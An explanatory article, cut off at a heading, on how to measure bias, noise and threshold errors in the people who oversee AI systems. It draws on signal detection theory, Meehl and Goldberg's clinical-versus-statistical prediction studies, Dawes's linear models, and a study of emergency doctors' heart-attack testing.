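# Detecting and correcting systematic error in the people who oversee AI systems

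## What it means for an overseer to be wrong, and what to measure it against

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people check what AI systems produce or do, with the power to correct or stop them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and considers it successful if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer is a person whose judgment is used to check, rate, approve or stop what an AI system does.

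Some of the mistakes overseers make follow a pattern. A person may miss the same kind of fault every time, or grow less careful over a long shift. Psychologists, doctors, forecasters and security agencies have worked for decades to find and correct such patterns in human judgment. Nearly all their methods compare a person's judgments with some standard. The AI's own answer is the wrong standard for judging the people who oversee it, although it is the easiest one to use.

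### Who oversees AI systems

Raters score answers from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and developers then train the model towards the answers that raters prefer. Approvers watch an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks such as editing files or running commands, and allow or refuse its actions. Professionals such as radiologists, benefits caseworkers and police officers receive a recommendation from a system and may override it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes those of these people who are experts in the subject from those who specialise in spotting AI failures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people by how closely they are involved in decisions. People "in the loop" approve each decision, people "on the loop" watch and step in on exceptions, and people "over the loop" set objectives and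 review overall performance.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to deal with risks that remain despite technical safeguards. If raters share a bias, training can pass it on to the model and so to everyone who uses it. If an approver accepts every action without checking it, the agent runs unsupervised while the records show human approval at every step. Gaube and colleagues warn of this illusion of control, and add that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own.

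### Bias and noise

Suppose a reviewer scores the riskiness of AI answers from 0 to 100, and someone knows the right score for each. The reviewer's errors (given score minus right score) have an average and a scatter. The average is the bias, and the scatter around it is the noise. The usual measure of total error, the average of the squared errors, splits exactly into the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

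A reviewer who scores answers 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points around that average, has a mean squared error of 100 + 25 = 125. Averaging the independent scores of four such reviewers reduces the noise variance from 25 to 6.25 but leaves the squared bias at 100. The mean squared error falls to 106.25, a 15% reduction for four times the labour.

Noise still deserves attention. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who spent most of his career on bias, told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that he suspected noise was the worse source of error in many situations. But adding reviewers reduces only the error they do not share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates this for a panel whose members' individual biases correlate at 0.9, as they might after identical training. Twelve such people remove bias about as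 well as 1.1 independent people would, while the noise in their average drops to 0.29 of one person's. The panel's verdicts therefore become steadier but stay almost as far off. This result comes from a formula, not from measurements of a real panel.

Whether an error counts as bias or noise depends on the group over which one averages. A reviewer who always scores 10 points high is biased, but that reviewer and a colleague who always scores 10 points low have, as a pair, no average bias and plenty of noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the ideas of Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein to radiation oncology, assesses error across the team. One oncologist who consistently outlines larger target volumes than another contributes "level noise". Differences in how oncologists respond to particular tumour types are "pattern noise", which includes the passing effects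 of tiredness and time pressure. Arbuzov assesses each person separately and counts as bias any error that persists in that person from case to case. This individual view is more useful for finding out which overseers err and how to correct them. Systematic error is then error in the same direction across similar cases, whether in one person or a whole workforce, and averaging over more cases does not remove it.

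### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

In most oversight, the overseer either flags an item or lets it pass. Two rates describe how accurate these decisions are. The hit rate is the share of bad items that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the overseer flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since an overseer can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything.

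Signal detection theory explains why the two rates move together. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In the paper's made-up numbers, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so any reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The doctor has to pick a cut-off, say 30, and call everything above it diseased. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but misdiagnoses more healthy people, and raising it does the reverse. No cut-off eliminates both errors, because the two ranges overlap.

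An overseer of AI is in the doctor's position, with a private feeling of suspicion in place of the pressure gauge. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells bad items from good ones, that is, how little the two distributions overlap. The threshold is how much suspicion it takes before the overseer flags. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formulas for a person who checks AI-assisted work, with H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

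sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. A d′ of zero means the overseer flags good and bad items equally often. A higher c means the overseer is more reluctant to flag anything.

Swets and colleagues use a breast cancer example to show why it helps to separate sensitivity (d′) from response bias (c). Under a stricter rule for calling a mammogram suspicious, readers find 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. Under a looser rule, they find 95% and flag 50%. Readers using the looser rule look much better if we count only the cancers found, and much worse if we count only the false alarms. Yet d′ is nearly the same under both rules, about 1.7 and 1.6, while c falls from 0 to about −0.8. A hospital could therefore find the extra 15 cancers in every 100 by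 telling its readers to use the looser rule, but this would produce 30 more false alarms per 100 healthy women. To find those cancers without the extra false alarms, it would need better images or better readers.

Where the threshold ought to lie depends on how common bad items are and on what each error costs. In the form that Peh and colleagues use, the overseer should flag an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad item as from a sound one, where

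β = (share of sound items ÷ share of bad items) × (stakes on a sound item ÷ stakes on a bad item)

The right threshold for flagging an item depends on the ratio of sound items to bad ones and on the stakes of each. If 5% of items are bad, that ratio is 19 to 1. The stakes on a bad item are the benefit of catching it plus the harm of missing it, and those on a sound item are the benefit of passing it plus the harm of flagging it. An overseer who seldom flags anything may be right to do so if errors are rare and do little harm. An overseer's threshold is wrong when it does not suit the stakes.

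Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework for human overseers of AI, covering unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. For unfairness, somebody must choose a standard of fairness before any output can count as a hit or a false alarm. The labels also vary between authors. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" means accepting correct advice from an AI and a "false alarm" means accepting incorrect advice. This reverses the labels but uses the same information, so d′ is the same.

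### What to compare an overseer with

Calculating any of these quantities requires someone who can tell which items were bad. An overseer is scored against a standard of comparison, for which there are five main candidates.

- Later outcomes: the patient does or does not have the heart attack, and the earlier judgment can go beside the fact, though often only for cases in which the judge chose one of the options (the problem of selective labels).
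- Planted test items: someone mixes items with known right answers into real work without telling the reviewer which they are, as airports do with baggage screeners.
- Other judges: several people assess the same case independently, and the differences between them stand in for error.
- The same judge again: the overseer meets an old case a second time, and a changed verdict reveals noise or, over months, degradation (a fall in performance from fatigue, habit or lost practice).
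- Random variation of something that should not matter: an experimenter decides by lot, for instance, which author's name stands on an answer, and a difference in average verdicts is bias even if nobody knows the right verdict.

Of these, only outcomes and planted items yield hit and false-alarm rates directly, and planted items do so only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Comparison with other judges is convenient because it doesn't require a right answer. Kahneman described an insurance company whose executives expected its underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the actual difference was about 55%. Such a comparison reveals noise, but not a bias that all the underwriters share.

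The choice of other judges also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares panels of three experts and of five crowdworkers who rated model outputs. Differences between the systems that produced the text accounted for about 27% of the variation in the experts' mean ratings and 1% in the crowdworkers'. The same ratings from a new reviewer could score well against one panel and badly against the other.

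The rarity of bad outputs also makes an overseer's hit rate hard to measure, especially against outcomes. If 5% of an AI's outputs are bad, a sample of 100 contains about five bad ones. If the true hit rate is 80%, an estimate from five bad outputs has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 4 points takes 100 bad outputs, which means a sample of about 2,000, each with a known answer. Planting errors in the sample avoids the need for one this large.

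Small samples also produce hit rates of exactly 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a common correction that adds half a hit to the count of hits and one to the number of bad items, and does the same for false alarms and good items. This can distort d′ when bad items are few and good ones many. With 20 bad items and 380 good ones, a reviewer who flags nothing gets a d′ of about 1, solely because of the correction. With 20 of each, the same reviewer correctly gets 0.

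### Why the AI cannot be the standard

Organisations can easily measure how often an overseer agrees with the AI, but both agreement and accuracy can rank a reviewer who catches no errors above one who catches most of them. Suppose an AI errs on 5% of items. A reviewer who approves everything agrees with it 100% of the time and is right on 95% of items. A second reviewer reads the items, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 2,000 items, this reviewer flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and 95 of the 1,900 good ones, and so agrees with the AI on 91.25% and is right on 94.25%.

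The table adds three more reviewers of the same 2,000 items.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Agreement with the AI | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Reads the items | 80% | 5% | 91.25% | 94.25% |
| Flags 8.75% of items at random | 8.75% | 8.75% | 91.25% | 87.1% |
| Reads equally well, with the threshold that maximises the share right | 52% | 0.8% | 96.7% | 96.9% |
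| Never errs | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |

Agreement with the AI doesn't work as a score for overseers. A perfect overseer would score only 95%, because they would reject the 5% of answers that are wrong, while someone who approves everything would score 100%. Someone who flags answers at random would score the same as someone who reads them and flags just as many. If the AI's answer is correct by definition, there are no bad items, so the hit rate, the share of bad items an overseer catches, is undefined.

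Plain accuracy fails less obviously. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, made the point about doctors: where 5% of patients have a disease, a physician who always declares it absent is right 95% of the time. Metz also constructed two tests, each right on 87% of the same 1,200 cases, one of which found 70% of the disease and the other 40%. Accuracy weighs a missed error and a false alarm equally, and few organisations would. In the example with 2,000 items, the reviewer who reads prevents 80 errors at the price of 95 false alarms, which is a good bargain as soon as a miss costs about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. Managers who reward accuracy do worse than misrank people. They give the careful reviewer a reason to move to the table's fourth row, where the scores for accuracy and agreement both rise and 48 bad items in 100 get through where 20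 did before. (That row assumes the normal curves behind d′.)

A different and stronger AI could help supply the right answers, but it is another judge, with the same kinds of limits as other judges. Arbuzov notes that the errors of language models correlate. When the stronger AI shares an error with the AI under review, a human reviewer who catches the error is recorded as raising a false alarm. An organisation most needs human reviewers to catch these shared errors.

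The problem with agreement also affects deferral and automation bias, two terms that writers on oversight often conflate. Deferral is adopting the AI's position, whether or not it is correct. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Deferring to a system that is nearly always right may be sensible, and a person may also defer for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), mentions operators who fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right, and others who feel unqualified to challenge it.

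The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, as a classic case of automation bias. From 2017, they used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the decisions, but they frequently followed the tool. This shows that they deferred to it, but not that they checked it too little. Establishing that would require comparing how often they followed the tool when it was right with how often they followed it when it was wrong.

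## Clinical psychologists compared with statistical formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared predictions about people made by professionals weighing the evidence in their heads with predictions made by a fixed rule, such as adding up test scores. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, put the number of studies in the book at about 20. The rule was at least as accurate as the professionals in all of them, once the inflated statistics of one study that Meehl had counted in the clinicians' favor are corrected.

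Perhaps the earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. For each person, Burgess counted how many of 21 equally weighted factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly more accurate than the count about who would succeed and much less accurate about who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with a formula that predicted new students' grades from an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus several more tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. They did about as well as the formula for women and worse for men.

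### Telling psychosis from neurosis

Meehl then picked a task that should have favoured clinicians. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Clinicians believed that psychotic and neurotic patients differed in the pattern of these scores, so the meaning of one score depended on the others. If they were right, a formula that only adds and subtracts scores should do badly.

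Meehl collected the profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis (47%) or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience used the profiles to rate each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed these ratings. Accuracy here is the correlation between rating and diagnosis, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

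| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Linear model of a psychologist, on average | 0.31 |
| Mean rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula with five scales | 0.44 |
| Best-fitting linear formula with all 11 scales | 0.46 |

The simple formula adds three of the scores and subtracts two others. None of the 29 psychologists matched it over the whole set, although in one sample of 92 patients the average psychologist did slightly better (0.43 against 0.39). Goldberg also looked for the supposed patterns by other means and did not find them. According to the abstract of his 1969 study, quoted by Gray (2013), neither experts nor a range of more complex statistical methods improved on a simple linear function when tried on new cases.

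Meehl made every psychologist spread the ratings over the scale in the same proportions, so nobody could call more patients psychotic than a colleague did. These correlations therefore measure how well each psychologist ranked the patients, which is close to sensitivity, but not where each would have set the threshold for calling a patient psychotic.

### The lens model equation

A psychologist with a low correlation may be giving the wrong weight to the scores, or may be weighting them sensibly but differently from one day to the next. An equation from the 1960s separates the two. It belongs to the "lens model" of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which the judge sees the fact of interest only through a set of cues, here the 11 scores. The analyst fits two linear formulas to the same cues. One predicts the diagnosis, and the other predicts what the psychologist will say. The second is the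 "model of the judge". The judge's accuracy r is then

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 when the judge's weights are as good as the best weights, and it falls as they diverge.
- Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis. This is a property of the task, and no judge can change it.
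- Rₛ is how well the linear model of the judge predicts the judge's own ratings. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, call it response consistency.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge picks up something valid that the linear formulas miss, such as a real pattern among the scores.

Goldberg's averages for the 29 psychologists were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The first term of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24, and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. They add up to 0.29, close to the observed average of 0.28. The two figures differ slightly because multiplying averages does not give the exact average of the products.

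In this task, wrong weighting reduced accuracy far more than inconsistency did. If this average psychologist had applied the same weights with perfect consistency, Rₛ would be 1, the second part would vanish, and accuracy would be 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. If the psychologist had used the best weights but remained as inconsistent as before, accuracy would be 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.40.

A low Rₛ can mean that a judge is inconsistent or that the judge consistently follows a nonlinear rule. Showing the judge some old cases again would distinguish between the two. Goldberg notes that for many clinical tasks a linear model predicts judges' judgments about as well as their own repeat judgments do, so nonlinear rules can explain little of how they judge.

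An organisation that lacks right answers can still estimate an overseer's weights and Rₛ from the overseer's ratings alone. This can show, for example, that a reviewer relies heavily on a feature that ought to be irrelevant. G, Rₑ and C all require the true outcome. If the organisation used the AI's verdict in place of the true outcome, it would get a value for G, but that value would measure how closely the overseer's weights resemble the AI's.

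### Replacing a judge with a model of that judge

Goldberg's most surprising result was that statistical models of the psychologists were usually more accurate than the psychologists themselves. Each model was built from one psychologist's ratings, without using any diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. The pattern also held on new cases. When the models were built on half the profiles and tested on the other half, 86% were more accurate than their psychologist, and 72% were when built on only a tenth of the profiles. The average gain in accuracy was small, about 0.03 in the full set and 0.02 with the smallest samples.

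A model of this kind (researchers call the procedure "bootstrapping") keeps a judge's typical weights and applies them identically every time. The noise that comes from boredom, fatigue and distraction drops out. So does any valid insight that the linear model cannot express. Subtracting the judge's accuracy from the model's gives the balance between the two:

gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

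For the average psychologist, removing the inconsistency raised accuracy by 0.07 and losing the insight lowered it by 0.05, a net gain of about 0.03. For the mean rating of all 29 psychologists, the loss was larger than the gain. Averaging had already removed most of the noise and raised Rₛ to 0.89, and a model of the mean rating was slightly less accurate than the mean rating itself (0.33 against 0.35).

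The procedure does not correct bias. If a psychologist mistakes an uninformative scale for a sign of psychosis, the model will repeat the error in every case. If all the psychologists share the misconception, a model of their average judgment preserves it, as Cronbach and Gleser warned in a passage that Goldberg quotes. A model of a psychologist who rates everyone two steps too high would also rate everyone two steps too high, and the correlation would not change.

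People need outside information to correct the weights they give to cues. Karelaia and Hogarth compared kinds of feedback across experiments in which people practised a prediction task. Telling people how the cues related to the outcome improved G × Rₛ, the part of accuracy that depends on the judge. Telling them only the outcome of each case showed no benefit, and neither did showing them their own weights. Most of these experiments took place in laboratories with a few artificial cues, so the size of the benefit may differ in professional work. The result still suggests that an organisation that knows what its overseers overlook should tell them directly, because they may not work it out from individual corrections.

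### Equal weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tested how good judges' weights are by comparing models of the judges with models whose weights were random. Dawes and Corrigan put all cues on the same scale, fixed only the direction of each cue (a higher test score counts towards better grades, for example), and drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each data set. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

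| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
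| Value of ellipses under an artificial rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, and equal weights did better in all five tasks. This changes the interpretation of Goldberg's finding, since a model of a judge may need little more than a linear form and the correct signs to succeed. The exact sizes of the weights matter less than one would expect, because different weightings of the same cues tend to rank cases similarly. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80.

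Choosing the cues matters much more. Goldberg's simple formula also uses equal weights, but only on five selected scales, and it reached 0.44, compared with 0.34 for equal weights on all 11. According to Dawes, experts know which cues to look for and in which direction each one points, but are poor at combining them. In a study by Einhorn that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

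### How far the result extends

Grove and four colleagues later searched for every comparison of human and mechanical prediction in health and human behaviour since the 1920s, and published the full analysis in 2000. They found 136 studies with 617 comparisons. Grove and Meehl count a study as a clear win for one side if the difference reached 0.1 on a common scale of effect size, which is roughly the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By that measure, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal, and 8 favoured the clinician. The clinicians' experience and years of training made little or no difference.

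The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl plausibly attribute them to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. The 64 ties deserve as much attention as the wins, because they mean that in nearly half the studies a formula would have brought no practical improvement in accuracy. The argument for using a formula in those cases is that it costs less.

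Models of judges have a similar record. Across 259 prediction tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth gathered from 78 papers, the judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated average for models of them was 0.64. The advantage was smaller for experts and for people who had a chance to learn the task. Dawes knew of one published failure, a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified about 74% of the firms correctly, and their models about 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after correcting the lopsided distributions of some financial ratios, and 72% of the models then did better than the officers they were based on. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were correct for about 80% of the firms.

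### Objections

Many clinicians object that such studies deprive them of the information they use best. This is a fair criticism of Goldberg's study, in which the psychologists saw no patients and worked from profiles of 11 numbers, a format well suited to formulas. It is a much weaker criticism of the wider literature, because the clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the 136 studies and had less in none. Formulas can also use impressions from an interview once somebody records them as ratings. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting the results of electroshock therapy consisted largely of psychiatrists' impressions, and it was far more accurate than the psychiatric staff's own forecasts.

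Rare, decisive facts are a harder problem. In Meehl's example, a formula correctly predicts that a professor will go to the cinema every week, until the week the professor breaks a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. If clinicians often had such knowledge, they should have beaten the formulas in more than 8 of the 136 studies. But a fact that decides one case in 500 barely changes average accuracy, so these studies cannot show that clinicians miss such facts. In some jobs, that one case matters more than the other 499. The danger is that people will treat too many cases as exceptions. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula because it made "obvious errors", although no one had ever found a clinician who made fewer errors overall. He suggests that clinicians record their predictions before the outcomes are known. Recording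 the formula's predictions as well would show whether a person's overrides do more good than harm.

Critics also object to the criteria used to score predictions, because grades are a shallow measure of a student and a psychiatric diagnosis is itself a clinician's judgment. Dawes answers that nobody has produced a better criterion on which clinicians outperform formulas. This puts the burden of proof on the critics but does not show that they are wrong. Random error in the criterion matters less because it lowers the correlations of both clinicians and formulas. But it distorts comparisons between studies, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticizes earlier reviews for not correcting for it.

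Systematic error in the criterion is more serious. Goldberg marks three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, which usually means the diagnosis was made without sight of the test scores. In those three, the simple formula still did better than the average psychologist, with correlations of 0.45, 0.46 and 0.27 against 0.16, 0.15 and 0.20. That removes one source of bias, but the hospitals' diagnoses could still have been biased in some other way. A formula fitted to biased diagnoses reproduces the bias and scores well for doing so, while a psychologist who avoids the bias scores lower.

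## Emergency doctors deciding whom to test for a heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied when emergency doctors err in deciding whom to test for a heart attack. They used whether patients later had a cardiac arrest or died, a more objective standard than the hospital diagnoses in Goldberg's study because these events can be observed without relying on anyone's diagnosis.

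In this study, a heart attack means a sudden blockage in an artery that supplies the heart. A doctor who suspects one can order two kinds of test. A stress test, often done on a treadmill, costs about $4,000, according to the appendix to Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021). It can suggest a blockage but not confirm one. Catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes a thin tube into the arteries of the heart, costs about $28,000 and occasionally causes a stroke. It shows the blockage directly, and the cardiologist can insert a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open, during the same procedure.

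### The data and the risk model

The study covers 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to one large teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. It leaves out people aged 80 or over and people with illnesses such as advanced cancer, who might gain little from invasive treatment. Doctors ordered a test after about 3% of visits. The study counts a test as positive if it led to a stent or bypass surgery, and 14.6% of tests did.

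Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a machine-learning model to predict which tests would be positive. It uses up to 16,405 facts about each patient, including age, earlier diagnoses and laboratory results, and the main symptom recorded on arrival. They excluded everything doctors learned during the visit, because a doctor who orders a blood test for heart damage already suspects it. They trained the model on three quarters of the patients, and most of the results come from the remaining quarter.

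The model is used only to sort patients into groups by predicted risk. The analyst then uses the outcomes of the patients in each group to judge whether the doctors made a mistake. The formal argument holds for any group of patients, however the analyst picks it, so the model does not have to be accurate. A poor model would cause the analyst to miss many mistakes, but it could not make a good set of decisions look bad, as long as the outcomes come from patients who were not in its training data.

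### Tests that found nothing

The table divides the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk. The last column applies the same cut-offs to all patients, most of whom fall into the lower groups.

| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per year of life gained | Share of all patients whom doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
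| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

If a hospital will pay up to $150,000 for a year of life, a common limit in such calculations, its doctors could have skipped 62% of these tests. The average doesn't show this, because the cost over all tests was $89,714 per year of life, well below the limit.

The finding of over-testing holds even if doctors had reasons for testing that the records, and therefore the model, lacked. If those reasons had predicted blockages well, more of the tests would have found one. The finding does depend on how one values a test. The calculation assumes, based on clinical trials, that treatment removes a quarter of the harm of a blockage, and it assigns no value to the reassurance of a negative result.

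### Patients nobody tested

Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group. Nobody knows what the other patients' tests would have shown (the problem of selective labels), so we can't assume that leaving them untested was a mistake.

| | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 7,320 | 238,945 |
| Result of a test | Known: 14.6% positive | Unknown |
| Other evidence | Health after the visit, which treatment may have changed | Health after the visit: 1.1% had a serious heart event or died within 30 days |
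| Mistake to look for | Testing patients who predictably had no blockage | Sending away patients who predictably had one |

The model's predictions cannot substitute for the missing test results of untested patients. Among the patients held out from training to check the model, doctors found 266 blockages. If the model's predictions were correct, there would be another 2,738 among those who were not tested, and doctors would be missing about nine heart attacks in ten. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible. The model learned to predict test results from patients whom doctors chose to test, and doctors base that choice partly on information the model does not have.

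The researchers demonstrated this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that were available for about 29% of visits. Doctors made good use of the ECGs, which the original model lacked. They were more likely to test patients with a warning sign called ST elevation, and among patients with the same predicted risk, those with the sign were 25 percentage points more likely to test positive. When the researchers gave a new model the ECG recordings, predicted risk fell for about 97% of patients and for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

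Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to untested patients in the next 30 days. They counted deaths, cardiac arrests, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks diagnosed late. They counted a late diagnosis only if the patient also had a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, because hospitals have a financial incentive to record serious diagnoses. They set the threshold at 2%, the rate above which widely used clinical rules recommend testing.

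Untested patients as a whole had an event rate well below this limit, but in the top tenth of predicted risk, 15.6% had an event. That figure rests on a small group, with roughly 14 events in about 90 visits in the held-back sample. In the top two tenths together, about 540 visits, the rate was 8.3%. (The appendix, from an earlier version of the analysis, gives 5.9%.) The study will also have missed some events, because it had no data on diagnoses at other hospitals, including a large one two blocks away.

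### Whether the doctors had good reasons

These events show that the patients were at high risk, regardless of what the doctors had observed. Testing might still not have helped, since a doctor may recognise a probable heart attack and decide that the patient is too frail for a stent.

To deal with this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked whether untested patients had been given an ECG or a troponin test. Doctors who suspect a heart attack order an ECG, even for a patient who cannot have invasive treatment, because the result guides medication and monitoring. They usually order a troponin test too. Patients who had neither are unlikely to be people whom a doctor suspected of having a heart attack but chose not to test further. In the highest-risk quarter, 7.5% of all untested patients had an event, compared with 4.3% of those without an ECG and 6.6% of those without a troponin test.

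This answers much of the objection, but the estimates are imprecise. The appendix gives similar rates for the highest-risk fifth, 4.2% and 6.3%, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.7 percentage points, so only the troponin group's rate is clearly above 2%. Age provides some further support, since the high-risk untested patients were 58.5 years old on average, close to the 57.8 of tested patients and ten years younger than patients with a recorded reason to avoid treatment. However, the count includes deaths from any cause, and people at high risk of a heart attack are often ill in other ways.

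Comparing shifts gives a better estimate of the effect of testing itself. Triage nurses influence what the doctor notices, and some shifts led to more tests than others. Patients did not choose their shift, and those on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and known risk factors. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift had no detectable effect on health, but among the fifth at highest risk it reduced deaths within a year by 2.6 percentage points, or 34%.

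The size of that effect is hard to believe. On Monday evenings, the tenth of shifts that tested most tested 19.9% of the highest-risk patients, and the tenth that tested least tested 16.8%. Three extra tests per 100 patients could hardly prevent 2.6 deaths. The gap is much wider in another of the paper's statistical models, where the top quarter of shifts tested 32.3% and the bottom quarter 5.8%. Even that gap would mean about ten deaths prevented per 100 extra tests, while the study's own cost calculation implies about two (if 43% of tests are positive, a fifth of blockages are fatal and treatment prevents a quarter of those deaths). The estimate is imprecise, and chance may have inflated it, or some triage teams may be better at spotting serious illness of every kind. The comparison supports the claim that doctors test too few high-risk patients, but it does not establish how many lives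 more testing would save.

The same shifts show why ordering doctors to test less would not solve the problem. On low-testing shifts, doctors cut testing from 3.0% to 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, but also from 32.3% to 5.8% of the highest-risk patients. They had raised their threshold for testing without getting better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. In a cautious simulation, better decisions would reduce the number of tests by 47%, yet 29% of the remaining tests would go to patients whom doctors currently leave untested.

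Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated the main analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people. About 53% of tests exceeded the cost limit, and the number of missing tests was at least 18% of the number doctors ordered. This larger sample shows that the pattern is widespread, but it is weaker evidence that the doctors were wrong because insurance claims contain no ECG or troponin results.

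### Too few facts and too much chest pain

To see how doctors make these mistakes, the researchers built a series of simple risk models, each allowed to use more facts than the last. The model that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49 facts, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. The extra information in the larger model helped predict which tests would be positive, but not whom doctors would test. Doctors gave roughly sensible weights to the facts they used and seem to have neglected many others that each matter a little. Of the high-risk patients they left untested, 74% were in the fifth of patients whose risk the 49-fact model understated most.

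Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors' reasoning was too simple, whereas Dawes and Meehl had concluded from the success of simple formulas that people's reasoning was too complicated. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that modern methods can fit complex patterns that older statistics could not, in which case both findings could be right.

Doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms, especially those that people associate with heart attacks, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. At the same predicted risk, a patient who complained of chest pain was 16 percentage points more likely to get a test. If the extra weight were justified, a risk score based on symptoms alone should improve the prediction of positive tests, but it did not. However, that check covers only tested patients, and a doctor can see how severe a pain is when the record contains only the words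 "chest pain". The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive.

More experienced doctors matched their tests to risk more closely. For each additional year since residency (specialist training), they tested the highest-risk patients about 0.6 percentage points more often. This is a correlation, and it could reflect which doctors stay in the job.

### What the data can prove without further assumptions

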